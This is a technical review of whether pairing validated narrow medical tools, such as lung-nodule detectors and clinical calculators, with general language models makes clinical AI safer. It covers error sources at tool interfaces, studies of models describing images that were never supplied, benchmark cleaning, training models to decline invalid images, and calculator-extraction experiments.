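# Pairing validated narrow tools with general AI models: does it make systems safer?

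## The design, its claims and where errors can enter

Some AI systems combine narrow tools with a general model. A narrow tool does one defined task, such as marking suspected tumours on a scan or computing a kidney score from blood values. A general model is a large language model that is trained for many tasks and takes instructions in ordinary language. If it also accepts images, it is called a vision-language model. In these systems, the tools handle perception and calculation, while the general model plans the steps, interprets the results and explains them. Researchers have built such systems for hospitals and industrial plants.

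People who pair validated tools with a general model hope the combination will be safer than the general model alone. General models are prone to fabrication, which means stating a finding, value or action that no input or tool result supports. If a tested tool examines the input and takes the measurements, the general model should have fewer opportunities to fabricate, and each result should leave a record that someone can check. In *RadAgents*, Zhang, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe handing perception of chest X-rays to "validated modules" so that the language model can concentrate on planning and synthesis. For calculations, Ahn (2026) writes in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* that "validated tools should compute, whereas language models should route, explain, and contextualize".

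### One scan, from question to report

Suppose a radiologist opens the chest CT of a 62-year-old former smoker and asks whether it shows a lung nodule that needs follow-up. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices, and a nodule is a small spot in the lung that is often harmless but sometimes an early cancer. The steps in this example follow a lung-screening workflow that *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues, 2025) outlines.

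The question goes to the general model, which here acts as the orchestrator, the component that decides which tool to call, what input to give it, and what to do with the result. The model can fetch the patient's earlier scans and smoking history from the hospital's databases. It selects a nodule detector from a list of available tools, each with a short description.

A surrounding program, the harness, runs the detector when the general model requests it. As Ahn explains, a language model only emits a structured tool call, in effect a filled-in form. Here the form might hold the detector's name and the scan's identifier. The harness executes the call and inserts the result into the text that the model works from at its next step. Tools from different makers can share one format for these exchanges, such as the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that covers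 tool descriptions, requests and responses.

The detector receives only images, without a question or patient history. It outputs a short record: one nodule, right upper lobe, 8 mm, part-solid, score 0.81. In the workflow of Bluethgen and colleagues, the radiologist reviews this finding first. The general model then assigns a category on Lung-RADS, a standard scale for lung-screening findings, loads a report template and drafts the text. The radiologist edits and signs the report, and the system sends the follow-up recommendation to the referring doctor.

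The literature calls a general model an agent when it works through steps like these in a loop, choosing each action based on the last result. The harness can also keep a trace, which is a stored record of the tool calls, results and stated reasons behind an output. For the former smoker, the trace would hold the detector's name, the scan it processed, the 8 mm record and the model's stated reason for the Lung-RADS category. All of this was a proposal when Bluethgen and colleagues wrote, and they noted that agentic AI had not yet entered radiology practice.

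### Four claims

The case for the design comes down to four claims:

1. A narrow tool can be tested more fully than a general model.
2. Using the tool removes fabricated perception.
3. The general model passes the tool's results on intact.
4. The trace lets a person find errors.

The claim about testing has the strongest support. A nodule detector takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output, so a hospital can test it on a thousand scans with known answers and count its mistakes. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing from the US regulator of medical devices, describes non-generative models as generally reproducible, even where nobody can fully explain them. Generative models produce new text or images, and developers may intend the output to vary for the same input. According to the briefing, uncertainty about the limits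 of that output can make it hard to confirm the bounds of a device's intended use. In August 2026 the agency published FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, according to the discussion paper, the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing on a representative sample. This favours the detector as a component, but counting its mistakes doesn't measure how often the general model will call it on the wrong scan.

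Researchers usually claim only that validated tools reduce fabricated perception. Bluethgen and colleagues list inventing a nodule and swapping left and right among the failures of agents built on models that combine images and text, and they recommend a hand-off to validated vision models. Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026), who built a medical vision-language model at Alibaba, accept in *ClinFusion* that dedicated models remain better at some specialised tasks, and they equipped their own model to call such tools. The mechanism is plausible because a detector that can only output nodule records cannot write a sentence about an imaginary fracture. It can mark a blood vessel as a nodule, but testers can measure the rate of such false positives. The general model still writes the report, however, and can add a finding that no tool returned. Bluethgen and colleagues say that tools and retrieved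 documents alleviate such risks but do not eliminate them.

Medical specialisation is not sufficient protection by itself either. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, cites a comparison in which general-purpose models scored 76.6% for output free of hallucination (fabricated content) and medically specialised models scored 51.3%. The specialised models also generate free text, so the result is not evidence about nodule detectors. It does suggest that what a component can output matters more than how much its training focused on medicine. The review's proposed remedy is to tie every statement in a report to a region of the image.

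The claim that results stay intact looks strongest for numbers. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes modular systems that keep deterministic calculation separate from narrative writing, so that someone can check the reported values against the source calculations. A few lines of ordinary code can do this for the 8 mm nodule. Changes in meaning are harder to catch. Bluethgen and colleagues imagine a radiologist who reports a "12 mm part-solid ground-glass nodule", for which the recommendation is another CT in three to six months. One agent shortens this to a 12 mm ground-glass nodule, and the interval becomes six to twelve months. Another agent turns it into a "12 mm pulmonary opacity", which has no clear recommendation. A check on numbers would pass all three versions because each keeps the 12 mm figure, even though the follow-up recommendation changes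 and is then lost.

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026), a chest CT system unrelated to RadAgents, offers clinicians a "fully inspectable trace" of intermediate decisions and tool interactions. Zhang and colleagues call their pipeline "auditable". Ahn wants systems to log tool calls, their parameters, citations and retrieved sources. Such a log should expose a call to the wrong tool, or an 8 mm measurement that became 18 mm in the report. It helps much less when the detector misses a nodule, because the trace looks the same as that of a clean scan. The stated reasons may also differ from what actually changed the answer. A trace or report is called faithful if it discloses what changed the answer. Roschewitz and colleagues were right to measure faithfulness separately from accuracy, since a complete log of calls does not guarantee it.

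### Validated and verified

All four claims depend on what "validated" means. A validated tool has been tested in a fixed version, against a reference standard, on a stated population, and has known error rates. "Verified", in the strict sense, means proved or exhaustively checked to meet a specification. A proof checker verifies in this sense. It tests each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic, so a theorem whose proof passes is correct in every case it covers. Few perception tools come near that standard, and it is hard to see how a nodule detector could, since nobody has a formal specification of what a nodule looks like.

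Regulators use the words more loosely, and by their usage a "verified" device is one that somebody has tested. FDA's 2024 briefing puts "verification and validation" in a single phase of a product's life, in which developers test accuracy and reliability. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the benchmarking and clinical confirmation described in the 2026 discussion paper are essentially verification and validation.

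A validation fixes the tool's version, the population, the reference standard and the threshold. In another invented example, the version is release 2.1 of the detector, and the population is current and former smokers aged 50 to 80, with low-dose screening scans from four hospitals. The reference standard, the set of answers that count as true, is the agreed reading of three radiologists. The threshold is 0.5, so the detector marks any spot that scores 0.5 or higher. The maker can then state the detector's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy cases it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would raise sensitivity or leave it unchanged, and would lower specificity or leave it unchanged, even though the underlying model stays the same.

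If any of these terms changes, the stated error rates no longer apply, but the detector will still return records in the same format. Inputs change often. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, note that older image-analysis pipelines depended heavily on the scanner protocol, the spacing of the points in the image and the reconstruction kernel (the filter a scanner applies to turn raw data into images). Later deep networks did not necessarily transfer to other institutions either. Zhang and colleagues restricted their experiments to frontal chest X-rays because most existing tools cannot handle the side view.

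A change of user is easier to overlook. The maker of a detector may set a low threshold so that it misses little, and rely on a radiologist to dismiss the false marks quickly. If a general model takes the radiologist's place, nobody has measured how readily it accepts those marks. The tool is the same, but it was validated with a radiologist using it.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, the FDA similarly holds that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, and that evaluating the underlying general model is no substitute. The agency also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates when another company supplies that model. Such an update replaces the model that operates every tool in the system.

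### Five interfaces

An interface is a point where one component hands something to another. Five interfaces in the design matter for safety: choosing the tool, giving it input, reading its result, handling a missing result, and reporting to a person. A high rate of completed tool calls is weak evidence that any of these works correctly. Ye and colleagues point out that a successful call does not show that the agent chose the appropriate tool or interpreted its output correctly.

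Errors can enter when the general model chooses a tool. It may call a pneumonia classifier when the question concerns a nodule, or it may call no tool and answer from its own interpretation of the images. The second error is harder to notice because the report can read just as well. Such errors are not rare. An oncology agent that Ahn reviews used tools correctly in 56 of 64 required calls.

A validated tool can still be given the wrong input. A single CT examination often contains several series of images, such as thick and thin slices, or images taken before and after contrast dye is injected. A detector validated on thin slices may well accept the thick ones and return a record. Bluethgen and colleagues consider an examination that lacks a crucial series. They say the agent should find out whether the hospital's archive left the series out, or change its plan, and they warn against looping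 or hallucinating a result.

Once a tool returns a result, the general model has to weigh it against everything else in its context, and it can make several kinds of error. A commission error is giving up a correct judgement because a tool or adviser supplied false information. For example, the model would have correctly reported no nodule, but it reports one because the detector falsely marked it. The override rate is the share of cases in which the model makes this error, out of those where it is right without the tool and the tool's result is false. A missed correction is keeping a wrong answer although the tool supplied the right one. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. The same terms apply to a radiologist who works with a tool.

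Errors can also enter when a system has several tools and they contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues found conflicts in 32.78% of their 1,147 cases (about 376). Their system retrieved similar X-rays with accompanying patient notes, used them to decide between the tools, and resolved 78.99% of the conflicts correctly. That is a respectable rate, but it leaves roughly 79 conflicts, about 7% of all cases, that the system did not resolve correctly. A separate check, used in 37.67% of cases, has a general model judge the tool outputs and filter out faulty ones. It can detect a bad output but cannot repair it. It also lets an untested component make the final decision on the results of tested ones, which is awkward for a design whose appeal lies in the testing.

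A missing result can easily be mistaken for a negative one. Bluethgen and colleagues give the example of an agent that misreads the output of a failed CT tool as "no nodules". An empty list can mean that the detector ran and found nothing, or that it crashed before it opened the scan. Unless the tool returns an explicit status along with its findings, the general model has no reliable way to distinguish the two cases, and its report is likely to say "no suspicious nodules" in both.

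Finally, a person reads the draft. The detector's record was backed by a score, a threshold and a validated population, but a fluent paragraph usually leaves these out. Bluethgen and colleagues describe a radiologist who misses a fracture after an AI output of "normal", and they classify the case under unclear roles and overreliance. The person is meant to catch errors from the other four interfaces, but a radiologist who trusts the draft will not open the trace to check for them.

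### A formula for the combination

Simple arithmetic shows how these errors trade off when the question has one right answer and one suitable tool. Let A be the accuracy of the whole system:

A = r[t·k + (1−t)·c] + (1−r)·g

Here r is the chance that the general model calls the right tool with the right input, and t is the tool's own accuracy. k is the chance that the general model keeps a correct result from the tool, and c is the chance that it corrects a wrong one. The last term covers cases in which the system does not use the tool properly, and g is the system's accuracy in those cases.

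With the invented values r = 0.9, t = 0.9, k = 0.95, c = 0.2 and g = 0.6, the terms inside the brackets are 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for correct results that survive and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for wrong results that the model repairs. Their sum, 0.875, applies in nine-tenths of cases, so it contributes 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875. The remaining tenth adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, for a total of 0.8475. If the general model scores 0.6 on its own, adding the tool raises its score by about 0.25, but the combination still falls short of the 0.9 that the tool scores alone.

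The table starts from these invented values and changes between one and three of them in each later row.

| Setting | Tool alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 0.90 | 0.848 |
| Every call correct (r = 1) | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| Every call correct, every result copied unchanged (r = 1, k = 1, c = 0) | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Better tool (t = 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.908 |
| Weaker tool (t = 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.713 |

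If every call is correct, the combination beats the tool only when the general model repairs more wrong results than it spoils correct ones, that is, when (1−t)·c is greater than t·(1−k). With t at 0.9 and k at 0.95, c would have to exceed 0.45. With t at 0.99 and the same k, the combination cannot beat the tool, because even a model that repaired every error would spoil about five times as many correct results. A more accurate tool therefore leaves the general model fewer errors to repair and more correct results to spoil. A weak tool leaves more room for improvement, as the last row shows.

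Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, measured the same ordering in accuracy on simulated chemical-plant faults, with 64.67% for language models alone, 77.43% for the combination and 83.33% for the tool alone. Kim separates source quality, how good each component is by itself, from integration quality, how well the procedure combines them. In the formula, t reflects source quality, while k and c reflect integration quality. Missed corrections lower k, and accepting the tool's errors lowers c.

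The formula applies only to the part of the job that the tool can do alone. A defender of the design can fairly point out that a script that copied the detector's output would score 0.9 and still be nearly useless, because it could not answer the radiologist's question, compare last year's scan or explain the recommendation.

It also treats c as a single number, although the same blurred scans may cause both the detector and the general model to make mistakes. If their errors were independent, the general model would be right on 60% of the scans that the detector gets wrong, and a system that always chose the correct answer when either gave it could reach an accuracy of 0.96. If the model fails on every scan that the detector fails on, no method of choosing between their answers can do better than 0.9. A buyer cannot determine which situation holds from the two separate accuracy figures.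 The value of g is also uncertain. It may differ from the model's unaided accuracy of 0.6, and could be lower if the model mistakes a detector crash for a clean scan.

Real systems also make more than one call. If a report depends on five calls, each correct nine times in ten and independent of the others, all five are correct only 59% of the time. In practice, one error causes another. In an example from Bluethgen and colleagues, a confabulated lesion leads to the wrong guideline, which leads to the wrong recommendation.

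Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If 20 of 1,000 screened people have cancer, a system that always reports "no cancer" is 98% accurate and has a sensitivity of zero. Two combinations with the same A can therefore differ greatly in the harm they do, depending on whether the general model tends to discard true marks or accept false ones. The formula has no term for declining to answer and passing the scan to a radiologist, which may be the best outcome for a doubtful nodule.

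## General models that read images themselves

People who add narrow tools to a general model assume that the model should not read the images on its own. Some radiologists instead propose a single model that reads every scan, compares it with earlier ones and drafts the report. If such a model were reliable, a hospital would have little reason to buy separate detectors or build an orchestrator that calls them.

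### One model instead of many products

Siddhant Dogra of New York University and three colleagues argued for such models, which they call generalist radiology AI, in the journal *Radiology* in September 2025. Carey's *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework* lists the features they want. The model should detect and characterise many kinds of finding, tailor its report on a normal scan to the reason for the scan, compare images over time, take the patient's characteristics into account, and give recommendations and state how uncertain they are.

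Narrow tools cover only part of the work of reading a scan. A tool may mark a lesion without indicating whether it looks benign or aggressive, and few tools compare a scan with earlier ones. They are also poor at using a patient's history, surgical notes or laboratory values, according to *Generalist radiology AI advancing finance operations and care*, a summary of the commentary. A radiologist therefore still has to review the whole examination.

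Matching one radiologist's range with narrow products would also be expensive, because a hospital would need a great many of them and some companies charge up to $100,000 for each, according to Radiology Business' *Experts push for new generalist radiology AI models*. Dogra's group warned that hiring another radiologist might at some point be cheaper. Each product also needs its own security review, integration work and local testing, which a hospital would do only once for a generalist model.

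Finally, Dogra's group expects a generalist to adapt more easily to data drift, the gradual change in scanners, protocols and patients that makes new images differ from those a tool was tested on. The group reasons that a generalist can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining.

Pairing narrow tools with a general model answers part of the complaint about coverage, because the general model can read the patient's history and earlier reports. The complaint about cost still applies, since the hospital has to license, install and monitor every detector. But it is uncertain how much a hospital would save by using a general model instead. In RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, Isabel Molwitz and colleagues point out that the same algorithm can have very different financial results depending on examination volume, staff costs and reimbursement.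 Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*, describes a study that measured the effect on workflow. A model that drafts X-ray reports made documentation 15.5% more efficient, with no loss of clinical accuracy.

The claim about drift is a forecast. It also complicates validation, because a model that changes its behaviour after a few examples no longer behaves as it did when it was tested. Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar (2024), in *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*, concede that real-world evidence will probably be harder to collect for a generalist, because hospitals can use it in so many situations. The 2025 proposal includes approving each function separately. A generalist would then have separate error rates for kidney stones and for fractures, much as narrow tools do, but all its functions would share one model, so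 an update that improved one could degrade another.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

A general model can replace detectors only if its answers come from the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Stanford by leaving the images out. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates. They sent the questions without system instructions, but added "Answer based on the image" to any question that could also make sense without an image.

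The team tested the frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also judged the responses. The team uses the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that does not exist. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. Every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The team then added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which developers use because it improves accuracy when there is an image. With this instruction, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

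Some of the mirages were clinical. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a non-existent chest X-ray and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery from a non-existent MRI. To find out whether such invented findings tend to be normal or abnormal, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five image types. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but answers naming a disease outnumbered these. The diseases included heart attacks and melanomas, which need urgent treatment.

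The prompts in that last experiment falsely stated that one image was attached, so the distribution of diagnoses was measured with a misleading prompt. The prompt is still realistic, because software that passes images to a model often adds such a line. The models detected a missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that other software uses, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a chat removed that advantage.

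A hospital system would normally send images through the programming interface, and uploads sometimes fail. A nodule detector that receives no scan may give the false impression that there are no nodules, but it cannot report a stroke at a specific location.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues next ran four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. They divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them and called the ratio the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The score ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks and was generally higher on the medical ones.

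On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level medical questions with images, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% correctly with the images and 43.9% (877 questions) without them. The 65.5% score includes answers the model could work out from the text, so it doesn't measure perception alone. Only about 22 percentage points depended on the images.

Part of the 43.9% is luck. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%. On yes-or-no questions, such as those the team took from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, it would score 50%. A model that scored 70% on these with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even if the wording gave no clues. High mirage scores on medical benchmarks therefore partly reflect the question format.

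Models can also answer correctly without the images for reasons other than luck. A question may describe the patient so fully that one diagnosis is much the most likely, test questions leak into training data, and the people or programs that write a benchmark leave patterns in it. To show how much such patterns can help, the team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on questions from the same source gave it an advantage, but if a model can get the top score without seeing any X-rays, high scores on the test are poor evidence that the other models can read them.

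Benchmark designers already try to remove questions that a model can answer without the image. They usually tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with omitting the image without telling the model, and GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in five and equally well in two. The team infers that a model proceeding as if an image were present draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. They did not examine the mechanism directly, and the added instruction may have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. Whatever the cause, the usual method misses some questions that a model can answer without the image.

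Their remedy, B-Clean, first runs every candidate model on the questions without images and without mentioning that they are missing. It then deletes every question that any model got right and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The table gives accuracy before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
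| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The cleaning procedure, B-Clean, exaggerates these drops. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would delete nearly half of a flawless benchmark. It also keeps the questions whose text points to a wrong answer, which probably explains how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on the cleaned microscopy questions, below the 20% expected from random choice. The cleaned benchmark therefore probably understates perception, while the full one overstates it. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for ranking the models that took part in the cleaning.

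### When the image is there

None of this means that models ignore images they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues say as much. Their own counts include a good counterexample. Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% of the MedXpertQA-MM questions without images and 77.8% with them, so the images contributed slightly more than half of its score. (This also conflicts with the team's statement that the images added less than the text in every pairing they tested, though the two runs may have used different settings.)

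It is difficult to tell from a single answer whether a model has read the image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a question put to the model InternVL3-38B about a dark mass in a scan. The model answered that the mass came from the pituitary gland whether it was given the right scan, an unrelated picture or a blank one. A radiologist who saw only the answer given with the right scan would have taken it for a reading of that scan.

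In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while the image was present. On VQA-RAD, a standard linear classifier identified mirage-like answers 72–75% of the time, on paired data where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose to 96–97% when the classifier used the difference between two matched answers, but a hospital would not have a matched pair for a single report. The label is also only a proxy, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model may examine an image properly and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it.

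Tests with real images show better results for report writing. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers a South Korean study in which thoracic radiologists accepted more than 85% of a model's chest X-ray reports, similar to the rate for reports written by radiologists. However, an acceptable report may still be incomplete, and the study used no reference reports. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, concludes that generative models still perform worse than specialists at complex classification.

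### Training models to decline

A system can screen for mirages while it runs. Asadi and colleagues cite a companion study of heart-imaging models in which an orchestrator compared each model's answers with those the same model gave without the image. The whole system's mirage rate fell to zero, although the individual models still produced mirages. This supports putting a check around the general model, even if the check is not a detector.

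Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tried to change the model itself. They trace mirages to the way vision-language models learn. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gives the correct answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores images then has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses them, by

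H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to some type of yes-or-no question is "yes" in 95% of the training examples. A model that ignores the image then loses at most 0.29 bits of information per question, compared with up to 1 bit if the answers are evenly split. Training also never includes a missing or mismatched image, so the model isn't trained to handle one.

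Their method, TIDE, first trains the part of the model that connects images to text, teaching it to match questions with the right images. It then shows the model each question four times: with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same domain and one from another domain. The model should answer the first and decline the other three. The researchers used 3,000 training questions from ten domains and tested on 1,000 others. Across 15 training runs on ten base models, the mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

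The averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained four times, show where the errors remain.

| Image shown with the question | Error counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

False refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% over the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false refusals. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A radiologist would soon stop using such a system. Adjusting the refusal threshold after training can recover some of the loss. The reported mirage rates are probably too high, since human checks showed that the automated judge overcounted mirages.

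The same-domain row matters most for a hospital, where a mix-up usually involves another patient's chest X-ray rather than an unrelated photograph. Mirages remained most common on chest X-rays. If a model is asked whether there is a nodule but is given the wrong patient's X-ray, nothing in the image would justify declining to answer. Training on images won't catch this error, but ordinary code that compares patient identifiers can.

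In one comparison, a separate screening model did nearly as well as retraining. Ahmed and colleagues placed an image-text matching model in front of the unmodified Qwen model to reject mismatched inputs. The mirage rate was 6.0% with both approaches, and the false refusal rate was 25.8% with the screen and 29.2% with the retrained model. The retrained model answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the screened model.

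### Medical tuning does not make a narrow tool

A buyer who distrusts general models may look for a medical one, but "medical AI" covers both narrow tools, such as the nodule detector, and medically tuned language models. A tuned model is a general model with extra training on medical text or images. Unlike the detector, it can still write any sentence.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) is the source of the comparison mentioned earlier, in which the median share of output free of hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical ones. It tested seven general and four medical models on seven tasks in medical reasoning and information retrieval. The reported Mann–Whitney U of 27 means that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general with a medical model. The exact probability of a result this lopsided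 by chance is 4 in 330, which agrees with the published p-value of 0.012. The published effect size is inconsistent with these figures, because 27 of 28 pairings should give a rank-biserial correlation of 0.93 in magnitude, and the abstract gives 0.64.

Other writers have changed the figure's meaning when repeating it. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026), a review covering scans and image reconstruction, cites it as evidence that narrow medical tuning can cause confabulation, although the original tasks did not involve reading scans. Its abstract also credits step-by-step prompting with "up to 86.4% hallucination reduction". In the original study, 86.4% is the share of comparisons in which such prompting significantly reduced hallucinations, not the size of the reduction.

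Other studies had similar results to the original. *MedHallu* (2025) found that, on most measures, general models were better than medically tuned ones at detecting hallucinated medical answers. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two clinical products built on language models, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), three medical models hallucinated in 44.6%, 55.7% and 57.3% of answers, while the general model Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated in 20.8%.

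The cause of that last gap is hard to establish. The medical models started from Mistral-7B, Llama-2 and the first Llama, all older than Llama-3.1, so their age could account for much of it. A fair test would compare one model before and after tuning. Ahmed and colleagues did something close to this for images when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on valid pairs of questions and images, some medical and some not. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, while its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

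## Clinical calculators as tools for a language model

A clinical calculator is a much simpler narrow tool than a nodule detector. It takes a few values from a patient's record, applies a published formula or points table, and returns a number, such as an estimate of kidney function. Doctors usually type the values by hand into a calculator on a website such as MDCalc, but a language model could take them from the notes instead. Because a correctly programmed calculator adds no errors, experiments with calculators show fairly directly which errors come from the general model.

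### The Goodell experiment

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 48 medical calculation tasks, and it answered incorrectly in about a third of 212 trials. They then compared three kinds of help in about 10,000 further trials: retrieval, which lets a model look up reference text before it answers; a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes; and OpenMedCalc, the team's own set of task-specific calculators that a language model can call.

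| Models | Wrong without help | Wrong with calculators | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-based | 88% | 16% | 5.5-fold |
| GPT-based | 64% | 4.8% | 13-fold |

The calculators helped more than retrieval or the code interpreter, but the paper's abstract gives no separate error rates for either of those. The abstract also pools the individual models into these two families. Ahn quotes the same four percentages in a later review.

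The 13-fold reduction is so large partly because unaided GPT-based models failed almost twice as often in these trials as ChatGPT had in the first round. Compared with ChatGPT's error rate of one-third, 4.8% would be a sevenfold reduction. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also criticised earlier tests of calculator tools, including this one, for using small or automatically built datasets. Its own benchmark covers 55 calculators.

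Newer models have replaced all the ones Goodell and colleagues tested. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, estimated that GPT-5.2-Thinking would answer 95–97% of the benchmark's questions correctly if it had the formula, a search engine and other tools. The estimate assumes that GPT-5.2-Thinking would solve every question that a weaker model had solved.

### Why an exact tool makes a clean test

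In the formula for the combination, an exact calculator has an accuracy of t = 1. The term for correcting the tool's mistakes disappears, which leaves

A = r·k + (1−r)·g

The remaining errors therefore come from the general model. It may choose the wrong calculator, extract the wrong value, fail to convert a unit or misreport the result.

Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues separated some of these errors in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026). They tested a small and a larger version of the open model Qwen2.5 on a corrected edition of MedCalc-Bench. The table shows accuracy on the 440 cases for which they had hand-written calculators.

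| What the model starts from | What does the calculation | Small model (7B) | Larger model (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient note only | Program the model writes | 39.6% | 57.6% |
| Note, formula and correct values | The model itself | 83.6% | 91.5% |
| Note, formula and correct values | Program the model writes | 84.2% | 98.6% |
| Patient note only | Hand-written calculator | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Correct values | Hand-written calculator | 100% | 100% |

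The first and fourth rows probably explain why calculators beat the code interpreter in the Goodell experiment. In both rows the model extracts the values from the note. A program does the arithmetic correctly, but the model still has to supply the formula from memory and often gets it wrong. Retrieval supplies the formula but leaves the arithmetic to the model.

The last two rows show the effect of extraction alone, which lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. The larger model was barely better than the small one at this step, but a weaker model, Mistral-7B, got only about 87% of the same cases right.

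These were favourable conditions. The 22 calculators used laboratory values, body measurements and dates, which a note usually states, and none was a points score that requires clinical judgement. MedCalc-Bench questions also name the calculator, so the model didn't have to choose one. The library had no calculator for the benchmark's other 660 cases and gave no answer for them.

### One wrong input, worked by hand

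The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. For a man, it is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. The calculator returns 53 × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 mL/min.

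Suppose his notes also contain a creatinine of 0.9 from an earlier admission, and the model extracts that value instead. The calculator returns 53 × 48 ÷ (72 × 0.9) = 39.3 mL/min. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is more than 50% too high. Many drug labels call for a lower dose when clearance is below 30, so this man could receive too much of a drug that his kidneys clear slowly.

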